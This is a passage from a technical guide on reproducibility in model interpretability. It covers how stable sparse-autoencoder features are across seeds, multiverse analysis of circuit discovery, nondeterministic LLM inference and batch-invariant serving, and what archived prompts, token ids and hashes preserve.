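| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Matching the closest pair first puts A1 with B1 and leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.00. The best assignment puts A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

Paulo and Belrose run the algorithm separately on the encoder and decoder directions. They count a feature as shared if both runs give it the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7. Two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.07 of zero, so chance alone would almost never produce a cosine that high. But two directions that just meet the threshold are still about 45 degrees apart.

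Features with similar directions may also respond to different inputs. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two features can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, or have decoder directions at right angles and always be active together. One run might learn a single feature for numbers, while another learns four features with that same direction, for years, prices, scores and page numbers. If the four divide the single feature's activity equally, each has an activation similarity of only 0.5 with it.

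A stricter test compares how removing matched features affects the model's output. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from a vision model's activations, separately removed its match from another run, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions.

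Li also calculated the error at the edited layer itself, which is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their strengths. If both features are equally strong and active in the same places, r and ρ are 1, and a cosine of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6. To stay within Li's limit of 0.25, the cosine would have to be at least 0.875. A feature that counts as shared by the usual threshold may therefore be a poor substitute for its match in an experiment that edits activations.

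### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order, and found that 42 per cent of the features were shared. For larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Song and colleagues argued that researchers can achieve higher consistency. They matched features one to one across runs, using the best overall assignment, and found an average cosine of 0.80 on Pythia-160M with a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k strongest features for each activation. This average doesn't mean that 80 per cent of features are shared. They chose the settings that gave the highest consistency over three runs, so the figure describes a tuned SAE and may be slightly inflated. Average similarity ranged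 from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common, which matters when searching for something as infrequent as doubt.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, identical except for their starting weights. On average, a feature had about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them.

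| Study | Model | Features per SAE | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Same partner, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average decoder cosine | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Any decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% |
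| Li | Two image models | 3,072 or 6,144 | Nearly the same effect when removed | 12–70% |

Results differ between studies partly because of the measures used, and partly because of the models and SAE sizes. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in larger SAEs. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds, and advise researchers to report stability alongside reconstruction error.

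Very high agreement between runs may mean that they had a common starting point. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between features with the same number in two runs on the model PaliGemma 2. Independent random starts would normally put similar features at different numbers, so both runs probably began from the same SAE. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found this effect in a type of SAE that researchers had promoted as stable. Giving an ordinary SAE the same non-random starting directions lowered its instability score on image data from 0.433 to 0.068, well below the 0.243 of the supposedly stable type.

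The analyst's settings also affect how much the seed matters. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, about 81 per cent of features were stable in a standard SAE with 62 active features per token, compared with 52 per cent in a TopK SAE with 64, but the standard SAE explained less of the variance (83 against 89 per cent). Paulo and Belrose also found standard SAEs more stable, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK more stable. One possible reason is that the standard SAE in Song and colleagues' study had many rarely active features, which lowered its average stability.

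The amount of training data can matter even more. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on fewer activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For a variant of TopK on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that matched the reference rose from 2 per cent with 5 million activations to 29 per cent with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these sizes, so low reconstruction error doesn't show that the features would stay the same with more data. More data doesn't remove the instability entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion activations, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent.

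### Artefacts or a sample of real features

Features without a match may be artefacts of training. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active less often than stable ones. Removing unstable features did little harm to reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when they removed four times as many of them as stable features. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of unstable features and 11 per cent of stable ones. Almost no features were stable when GPT-2's own weights were random, so stability helped to separate trained from untrained networks.

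The other interpretation is that a model has more real features than one SAE can hold, and each run finds some of them. Paulo and Belrose found unmatched features with accurate descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. If such features are real, a researcher who trains one SAE will miss others like them.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) develops this second view. They assume that activations are sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features and prove, under further conditions, that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested the prediction on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in the SAEs of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared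 26 to 59 per cent of their features. The same comparison with PCA gave at most 15 per cent, and mostly 0.

These results are good evidence that different runs share a core of features, but they don't establish that the unmatched features are real. If each run learned a sample from a larger set of features, adding seeds should gradually produce matches for all of them. In Paulo and Belrose's nine runs, the unmatched share fell slowly, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

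A third possibility, which fits much of the evidence, is that the unstable features span a real region of activation space but their individual directions depend on the seed, as in the three-dimensional example. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one run together span nearly the same region as those of another, though they caution that this may not explain every unstable feature. A researcher whose "doubt" feature has no match should check whether several features of the second SAE together reproduce it before calling it an artefact.

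### Fifteen thousand ways to find a circuit

Researchers have measured the effect of the seed alongside other choices most thoroughly for circuits. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would give the same account of how the model works, as regulators might require. Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the task of working out which person in a sentence receives an object.

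Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from published software. The plan contained 18,480 combinations, but one method for scoring connections crashed, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required threshold. The other 7,561 combinations each gave a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a claim about where the behaviour arises (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (few, a moderate number or many).

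If n_c combinations lead to claim c and N is the total, the probability that two different combinations lead to different claims is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The result was 73.2 per cent. The most common claim, reached in 41 per cent of the combinations, was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, reached in 28 per cent, was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers.

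Mahale then calculated how often the claims differ when both analysts make the same decision on one choice and all the others can vary.

| Choice held fixed | Pairs with different claims | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | – |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| Way of disabling the rest of the network | 70.1% | 3.0 |
| Method for scoring connections | 70.2% | 3.0 |
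| Threshold for the circuit's size | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Type of altered prompt used for comparison | 70.9% | 2.2 |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Seed | 73.1% | 0.09 |

Fixing the seed lowered F by only 0.0009. The seed in this study selects which prompts the program samples, so the figure does not measure how seeds affect the starting weights of an SAE or the layout of UMAP.

Even for prompt sampling, the figure measures how much less two analysts disagree when they use the same seed, which can differ from the effect of changing the seed. Suppose metric A gives "early" with seed 1 and "late" with seed 2, and metric B gives the reverse. Fixing the seed removes none of the disagreement between the metrics, even though changing the seed alone reverses both results. To measure the seed's effect, a researcher has to vary only the seed. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit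 Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that gradient-based methods find very similar circuits when they resample the data. They also warn that a different way of disabling the rest of the network can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

In the 73.2 per cent figure, two claims count as different even if they name the same layers and disagree only about the number of components. Among circuits with the same number of connections, the claims differed in 27.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 42.3 per cent for random circuits of matching size, so the discovered circuits do contain information about the model. The overall figure also depends on the mix of options. One of the four metrics supplied 52 per cent of the usable circuits because the others failed the threshold much more often. The study covers one model and one task, and other models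 and tasks could give quite different numbers.

### Different circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Two circuits can contain different connections and still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model must repeat a token from earlier in a sequence. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common tokens, rare tokens and several groups in between, with three extractions for each condition.

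The circuits differed between conditions and between repeated extractions in the same condition. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuit's performance. As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task that requires two different rules, and their tests correctly detected different computations. They conclude that the discovery algorithm returns one of many interchangeable circuits.

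If that also applied to Mahale's circuits, the conflicting claims would be different descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale replies that the circuits aren't interchangeable, because they get different examples right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60 per cent of examples, which is almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

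The reply shows that the circuits behave differently, but not that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for the task. About a third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and accuracy was as low as 51 per cent, so some may have captured very little of the mechanism. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for larger and more accurate circuits, which supports Mahale's point that their remaining mistakes are unrelated.

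The two studies are compatible because Makou and colleagues kept one discovery method and varied the inputs, while Mahale varied the methods and metrics on a different task. An analyst who finds two different circuits should therefore test each one on the examples used to find the other before claiming that the model has one mechanism or two.

### From a seed sweep to a multiverse

Mahale's design is a multiverse analysis, a method that Steegen and colleagues proposed in psychology in 2016. The researcher lists the defensible options for every choice, runs the analysis for all combinations, and reports how the conclusion varies. A seed sweep is a multiverse analysis that varies only the seed.

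In the invented study, the researcher might try three layers, two token positions, three UMAP neighbour counts and three minimum cluster sizes. That gives 54 settings, or 1,080 runs with 20 seeds each. Suppose the "doubt" cluster appears for at least half of the seeds in 18 of the 54 settings, nearly all of them at the original layer. The original seed sweep could not have revealed this dependence on the layer. The researcher should then limit the claim to the original layer.

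Researchers choose the settings, whereas seeds are drawn at random, so 18 out of 54 describes only the researcher's list and doesn't estimate a probability. Adding three unsuitable layers would double the number of settings and could reduce the share from a third to a sixth. For this reason, Mahale calculates no p-values across combinations. The researcher should fix the list before seeing results and report settings that produce no clusters.

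A multiverse analysis of the same 2,000 answers can't replace held-out data. It is most useful before the researcher freezes an analysis, when it can show which choices the claim depends on.

### The seed that trained the model

All these runs analyse one trained network. Training a language model also begins with random weights, so the weights that people download are one of many possible results. A pattern found in the released model can support a claim about that model. But a claim about how language models in general represent doubt requires other trained models, and testing more prompts on the same model is not a substitute. Even if five separately trained models all showed the pattern, the share of training runs that produce it could be as low as 55 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

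The coordinates of separately trained models don't correspond, so researchers can't compare directions across models by cosine, but they can check whether the same inputs cluster together in each model. Gordon and colleagues did this with the 510 clusters they had found in Pythia-14M. They processed the same texts with larger Pythia models, linked each point to its nearest neighbours, and measured each cluster's conductance, roughly the share of its links that lead outside the cluster.

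In every model tested, from 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the conductance was well below 1, compared with about 1 for random sets of points, so the groups weren't peculiar to one set of weights. The number of clusters was less stable. Clustering the larger models from scratch gave between 241 and 358. Because all the models saw the same training text, the shared groups may partly reflect obvious regularities in that text. Running the same analysis on networks with random weights would help to show how much of the grouping comes from the text alone.

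Agreement across model sizes is encouraging because the models differ in more than their seed. Disagreement would be hard to interpret, however, because either the size or the seed could be responsible. Studies have compared simpler units between training runs. Li cites an early study that matched the individual units of two networks and found that some had a clear partner, while others corresponded only as groups, much like the features of two SAEs.

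The direct test is to train the same architecture on the same data with several seeds and apply the same analysis to each model. For the largest language models, each extra seed would cost most of what the original training did, so researchers will usually have to run the test on small models.

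## What deterministic inference guarantees

A researcher can fix every seed in an analysis and still get different clusters, because the model may produce different activations when it processes the same questions again. Running a trained model is called inference, and inference is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. People use "deterministic" for three separate controls: always choosing the highest-scoring token, fixing the random numbers used for sampling, and making the arithmetic repeat exactly.

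### Greedy decoding, fixed seeds and identical arithmetic

For every token i that could come next, a language model computes a score z_i. The software turns the scores into probabilities with

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Lowering T gives more of the probability to the highest-scoring tokens. At "temperature zero", the software makes no random draw and always takes the token with the highest score, which is known as greedy decoding.

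At temperatures above zero, the software draws each token at random, and a fixed sampling seed gives it the same random numbers every time. The result can still change if the probabilities do. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.600, and the software picks it whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.600. If the seed gives 0.5998, a rounding error that lowers the probability to 0.599 changes the answer to "no".

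Arithmetic is bit-identical if every number the model computes, including every activation, is the same down to the last binary digit.

| Control | What it fixes | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | The rule for choosing a token | The scores, through rounding |
| Fixed sampling seed | The random numbers | The scores, through rounding |
| Bit-identical arithmetic | The scores and activations for a given text | The chosen tokens, if each run uses new random numbers |

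Some software also assigns random numbers by a request's place in the queue, so a request can get different numbers even with a fixed seed. Hydari and Iqbal warn in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that a seed usually can't remove numerical variation when someone else runs the model as a service.

### Why the order of additions matters

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after each operation. With ordinary 64-bit numbers,

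(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example. It adds eight numbers that should sum to zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives) in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. If the software rounds to bfloat16 after every addition, 256 + 1 gives 256, so adding 256, 1, 1 and 1 from left to right also gives 256. Adding them in pairs, as (256 + 1) + (1 + 1), gives 258, while the exact total is 259. Graphics cards usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the errors smaller, but the order of addition can still change the result.

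Both orders can occur on the same server. Servers process requests in batches to save time. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with rows of four numbers and a graphics card with two processors. With one row, the software splits the row between the processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four rows, each processor gets whole rows and adds the numbers in each from left to right. The total for the first row therefore depends on how many other rows are in the batch.

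### Eighty answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics card and got the same bits every time. The lab explains that ordinary inference doesn't use operations whose result depends on which of the card's thousands of threads finishes first. Many engineers had blamed the variation in answers on the unpredictable order in which threads finish. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same answers, but it processes each user's request in a batch that depends on what other people are asking.

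These servers lack batch invariance, the property that a request's numerical result doesn't depend on the other requests processed with it. To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. The 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

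All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the model gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the engineers replaced the relevant routines with batch-invariant ones, all the answers were identical throughout.

Outputs can vary even when batch size stays the same. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt repeatedly on an H100 graphics card, alone in its batch, and the text varied. At step 280, one token's score had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest change that bfloat16 allows for a number of that size, and a different token scored highest. Turning off one library's attention routine stopped the variation. Researchers should check that their own set-up repeats exactly before attributing differences to batching.

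### Remedies and their costs

Batch-invariant routines always add numbers in the same order. For attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might split the work into four parts of 250 when four processors are free, and into fewer parts when the server is busy. The batch-invariant version always uses blocks of 256, so there are three full blocks and one of 232. This wastes some capacity, because no single division is fastest for every batch.

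Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, offer deterministic inference as an option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a test with 50 trials per prompt. In normal mode, one prompt produced 18 different outputs, while in deterministic mode every prompt produced only one. vLLM's option is still in beta, according to its *Batch Invariance* page, which lists the supported models and hardware.

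Batch-invariant routines slow down every request in the batch, including those that don't need to be repeatable. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that making one of 11 requests deterministic on SGLang slowed the whole batch from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

The LLM-42 system generates tokens with the ordinary fast routines and then checks them. For each protected request, it feeds a window of recent tokens through the model again in a batch of fixed size, which always gives the same result. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, adds the correct next token from the check, and discards the rest. In the same test, it reached 911 tokens per second. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and in the worst workload the system recomputed 11 per cent of the tokens. A researcher studying activations would have to record them during the check, because the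 fast pass can produce the right token from slightly different activations.

Two other systems keep most of the ordinary routines but control the size of the batch. Zhao and colleagues' CoRun processes each prompt by itself, then generates text in batches of 256 places, filling empty places with dummy entries. A request may move to another place as others finish, so CoRun relies on position invariance, which means that a request gets the same result anywhere in a batch of fixed size and shape. This is a weaker property than batch invariance. BlockLock keeps the number of requests fixed, pads each prompt to one of a few set lengths, and leaves the protected request in the same place. The other prompts can then change without affecting that request's result, as long as the routines run identically each time on a batch of the same shape. Qi and colleagues found that without this control, only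 53 per cent of pairs of runs gave the same text when the other prompts changed.

| Method | Compared with | Result | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant vLLM, early version | Ordinary vLLM | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Batch-invariant SGLang | Ordinary SGLang | 34% longer on average | LMSYS |
| Batch-invariant vLLM, 2026 version | Ordinary vLLM | More than twice as long | Qi and colleagues |
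| LLM-42, with every request protected | Batch-invariant SGLang | Faster in seven of eight workloads, 6% slower in the other | Gond and colleagues |
| CoRun | Batch-invariant vLLM | 15% to 324% more tokens per second | Zhao and colleagues |
| BlockLock, all requests answered | Ordinary vLLM | 5% to 7% longer | Qi and colleagues |

The rows come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Among the newer systems, CoRun is slower than batch-invariant routines when a single request occupies a batch with more than 64 places, and BlockLock took 44 per cent longer than ordinary batching on one group of code-editing requests because it had to add so much padding.

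Many activation studies need none of these systems. A researcher who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can keep the prompts, their order and the batch size the same each time, so every addition happens in the same order. The researcher should publish the batch size and prompt order with the code, since another team that uses larger batches will get slightly different activations.

### Activations when the text is fixed

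Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much batch size changes activations. Khatri ran film reviews, text messages and quiz questions through three models in batches of 4, 8 and 16, and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size typically moved an activation by 1.3 per cent of its length in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 0.5 per cent in Gemma-3-4B.

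The changes had no consistent direction and grew little from early to late layers. In float16, which keeps three more binary digits, they were about 2³ = 8 times smaller, as expected from rounding. In the 32-bit format float32, at least 99.9 per cent of Llama's and Qwen's activations were bit-identical across batch sizes. Gemma's differed by about 0.00005 per cent, but Gemma ran on a different graphics card, so either the model or the card could be the cause.

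A 1 per cent change can affect which points are neighbours. If two answers lie 50.00 and 50.01 units from a third, a small shift can change which one is closer. Khatri compared each prompt's ten nearest neighbours in two bfloat16 runs, dividing the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in at least one. The typical result was 0.95, which would occur if, for example, about 27 per cent of prompts had one neighbour replaced and the rest kept all ten.

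UMAP builds its graph from each point's nearest neighbours, so slight changes in the activations can change the layout even when the seed is fixed. HDBSCAN could then give a different number of clusters. Khatri suggests that clustering-based methods are "more exposed" to rounding than the probes in the study, but did not run UMAP or any clustering algorithm. There seem to be no published measurements of how much batch size changes UMAP layouts, clusters or SAE features.

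In the invented study, the researcher could measure how much rounding affects the clusters by recording activations for the 2,000 saved answers once in batches of 4 and once in batches of 16, then running UMAP with seed 42 on both sets. If the two clusterings have an ARI of about 0.63, the median in the seed sweep, rounding changes the clusters about as much as a new seed does. If the ARI is 0.99, the researcher can ignore rounding.

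A frozen rule should be less sensitive, because only values close to a boundary can change sides. In the earlier example, the values come from a standard normal distribution and the boundary is at 0. If rounding shifts each value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 0.3 per cent of them, or 6 in 2,000, will cross the boundary. Khatri similarly found that changing the batch size in bfloat16 reversed only 0.14 per cent of probes' classifications of prompts.

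### Activations when the model writes the text

Rounding matters much more when the model generates the text, because one changed token becomes part of the input for every later token. When Khatri changed the batch size in bfloat16 with greedy decoding, 2.1 per cent of the film reviews and text messages got a different first token. By the twentieth token, the two runs differed in 25 per cent of cases. In float16 the figure was 3.6 per cent, and in float32 the tokens never differed in 5,610 comparisons per model.

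The activations at the twentieth token then came partly from different texts, and the typical overlap between lists of ten neighbours fell from 0.95 to about 0.45. An answer whose text stays the same can still lose neighbours, because the neighbours' texts may have changed. Across all the changes of batch size and number format that Khatri tested, 12.9 per cent of probe classifications flipped where the text had diverged, compared with 0.15 per cent where the recorded tokens matched.

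How soon texts diverge depends on the prompts and the model. Gond and colleagues ran 350 chat requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The texts typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then diverged quickly. Khatri's models continued raw text without the usual chat format, which may have led to more cases where the top candidates for the next token were almost equally likely.

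If the invented study's answers behaved like Khatri's, about 500 of the 2,000 would have different wording in a second bfloat16 run with another batch size. The researcher can avoid this by saving the text of every answer and feeding it back into the model to record activations. A second team that starts from the saved text then faces only changes of about 1 per cent.

Averages can hide these changes. At the twentieth token, 2.76 per cent of individual verdicts changed between runs, but probe accuracy differed by only 0.31 percentage points because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Similarly, the "doubt" cluster could have a 33 per cent error rate in both runs but contain different answers. A researcher who plans to describe individual answers should therefore compare the clusters' membership lists as well as their error rates.

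With deterministic inference, an unmodified model repeats its answers exactly, so any change after an intervention comes from the intervention. Suppose a researcher without deterministic inference adds a "doubt" direction to the model's activations, and 30 per cent of answers change. If 25 per cent would have changed anyway because a different batch size altered the rounding, most of the apparent effect is due to rounding. Even with deterministic inference, a tiny change to the activations in any direction can change an answer when two options are nearly tied, so the researcher still needs to compare the result with the effect of adding random directions of the same size.

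### What the guarantee covers

Zhao and colleagues state their guarantee as an equation. Let Y be the output for prompt x with sampling seed s, let C be the other requests on the server, p the request's position in the batch, and a the order in which requests arrive. Then

Y(x, s; C, p, a) = Y(x, s; C′, p′, a′)

for any other C′, p′ and a′, as long as the model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model across graphics cards stay the same. They prove this step by step. If a request's stored state and its random numbers are the same before a token, then so are its scores, the chosen token and the state afterwards. The same reasoning applies to activations, provided that the code for recording them doesn't change which routines the software uses.

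The proof assumes that each routine is position-invariant, which only testing can establish. Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts per model both alone and in a batch, and all the results matched. But they generated at most eight tokens per prompt, too few to reveal a rare difference. In an activation study, the researcher can test the guarantee more directly by saving the activations from two runs with different batches and checking that the files are identical.

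The guarantee doesn't cover other hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the type and number of graphics cards can change a model's responses even with greedy decoding. Large models often have to be split across several cards, which add up their partial results. According to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2026), batch-invariant routines don't remove the differences that come from splitting a model across, for example, four cards instead of two. A team with different equipment should therefore expect close agreement, not identical bits. BlockLock's guarantee is narrower still, because it doesn't cover a change in the number of requests per batch.

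The guarantee also doesn't cover other prompts. A model that gives the same answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" every time may still answer "Name Australia's capital" differently, and its activations on the two prompts will differ.

Nor does exact repetition support the researcher's interpretation, because a misleading cluster repeats just as exactly as a meaningful one.

### Does determinism hide a model's range of behaviour?

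*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, January 2026) argues against deterministic inference because a language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and a single fixed answer per prompt hides this distribution. The paper reports that tests with one deterministic answer missed rare but dangerous outputs and underestimated how often models fail when someone rephrases the prompt. It also found that reasoning methods that compare several attempts did much worse when every attempt was the same.

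If a model gives a harmful answer in 1 per cent of samples, greedy decoding will probably never produce it, however often the researcher repeats the prompt. With 300 independent samples, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

Bit-identical arithmetic doesn't require relying on a single answer. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, software can sample at random and still repeat any particular run if it saves the state of the random number generator. In its deterministic mode, SGLang uses the seed to calculate a random number g_i for each possible token, then picks the token with the largest z_i/T + g_i. The g_i follow a Gumbel distribution, which gives each token exactly its intended probability p_i. Changing the seed can therefore produce a different answer, which can be repeated by using the same seed again.

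Batching noise is also a poor substitute for sampling, because it rarely changes anything except near-ties. In the Feynman experiment, the two continuations must have had almost the same score, so sampling at a temperature of 1 would have produced them about equally often, but batching produced one 992 times and the other 8 times. Joshi and colleagues separate deliberate sampling from numerical noise and propose "distributional reproducibility" as a better goal, meaning that the frequencies of different answers stay the same across sets of runs.

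Their objection is stronger when computing time is limited. If deterministic mode takes 34 per cent longer, a researcher who could otherwise collect 1,000 answers will get about 750, and the margin of error for any frequency will be about 16 per cent wider. The extra answers may be more useful than exact repetition in a study that only reports frequencies, but a study that examines individual answers and their activations benefits more from being able to repeat them exactly.

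According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* page, deterministic mode uses a sampling seed of 42 by default. Someone who sends the same question 100 times without changing the seed will get 100 copies of one answer and might conclude that the model's answer never varies. In the invented study, the researcher could instead have the model answer every question with seeds 1 to 5, save each seed with its answer, and keep all five answers to a question together in either the discovery data or the held-out data.

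## What archived prompts and records guarantee

Suppose the researcher in the invented study publishes the 2,000 questions and answers, and a second team runs them through the same open-weight model. The second team records activations at the same layer, but the values differ from the originals far more than rounding could explain. Both teams used the same text, but a language model receives text as a sequence of numbers called token ids. Several steps between the text and the recorded vector depend on settings that a file of prompts doesn't contain.

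### Why the same prompts give different activations

Models trained for conversation use a format in which markers around each message show who is speaking. A short script called a chat template adds these markers and sometimes adds other text. In November 2026, Punglia and colleagues reported that the template of GLM-Z1, an open-weight reasoning model, ends with a marker that opens the model's thinking, so the last token of the prompt comes from the template.

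They compared activations just before and just after this addition, using 64 problems in each of eleven languages. The cosine similarity between the two vectors averaged only 0.645, and their difference averaged 86.5 per cent of the first vector's length. By comparison, changing the batch size in Khatri's experiments typically moved an activation by about 1 per cent. Two teams that report using "the last prompt token" could therefore record very different vectors. Punglia and colleagues used the position after the marker and did not test whether their results hold at the earlier position.

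Developers also change templates after release. In *Update tokenizer_config.json*, a discussion on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, the user erichartford asked the company Neural Magic to restore the official template in its copy of a DeepSeek model. Neural Magic had made the copy before DeepSeek updated the template to open the model's thinking. A copy of the change history for Google's Gemma 4, on a site run by Palo Alto Networks, lists template fixes in May and July 2026.

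A system prompt is a general instruction placed before the user's message, and the software may add one that the researcher never wrote. According to *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the tokenizer for the Dream-7B models inserts "You are a helpful assistant", while the LLaDA-8B tokenizer inserts nothing. Gemma-2-9B's template has no place for a system prompt, so *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) used its system prompt with a Llama and a Qwen model but not with Gemma. Part of any difference between Gemma and the other two could therefore come from the missing instruction.

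The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can differ too. The discussion *use_fast=False tokenizer broken* gives a string of run-together capitals that one version of a Mistral tokenizer splits into four tokens and another into eleven, because the second uses an outdated splitting rule. The last token is ".APPLICATION" in one version and "ICATION" in the other. Ordinary sentences should cause fewer problems, but small details can still matter. Mistral AI's *Tokenization* page lists templates that differ only in the spaces around their markers. A tokenizer that silently splits text differently is harder to notice than one that causes an error, as in *Last nights update to tokenizer files broke my tool*, where a user reported that new files no longer worked with an older software library.

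Truncation can move the recorded position as well. Punglia and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens, and without any intervention 78.8 per cent of the Telugu answers and 36.8 per cent of the Bengali ones reached the limit. A team that recorded the last token of each answer would often record the middle of a calculation, and a team that used a limit of 1,024 tokens would record a later point.

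The number format and batch size also change activations slightly, and arithmetic on different hardware may not be bit-identical even when everything else matches. The model's name doesn't identify its weights, because a developer can upload new files under the same name. Hosting sites give each version of the files a revision number, which researchers can cite.

The second team can find the cause most quickly by comparing the token ids first, then the recorded position, the weights and the number format. If all of these match, rounding in bfloat16 could plausibly explain a difference of about 1 per cent in the activations, but not one of 80 per cent.

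### What each record lets another person do

An archive should contain the input the model received, which may not be what the researcher intended to send. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a program searched for better settings for a small language model. With the chosen settings, the model gave more answers in a readable form, and the improvement held on a second set of questions. An audit then found that, in every past request the team could check, the software had sent the correct answer along with the question, as though the model had already given it.

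The team found the error by comparing the server's token count with the length of the intended prompt. Repeating the experiment on new questions had not revealed it because the new run used the same faulty software, and a published file of questions would not have revealed it either.

Sion kept a much fuller record for *Before the Choice* (2026), which tested whether a language model's activations contain information about a path the model considered but didn't choose. Sion recorded the model revision, number format, template and exact token position, and stored 62 vectors for each of 4,800 prompts. As a check, the program reran 20 prompts, and the results matched bit for bit. The first successful capture took about ten minutes and cost 58 US cents. The invented study's 2,000 vectors would need about 33 megabytes in float32, so storage is rarely a good reason to leave activations out.

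Sion also saved hashes of the stored files. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. With SHA-256, the usual method, changing one character in a file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

| Record | What another person can do with it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Read the questions, look for bias, try other models | What the template and tokenizer turned the text into |
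| Token ids and recorded position | Give the model exactly the same input | Whether the prompts suit the claim |
| Weight hash | Check that they have the same weights | How the developer trained the model |
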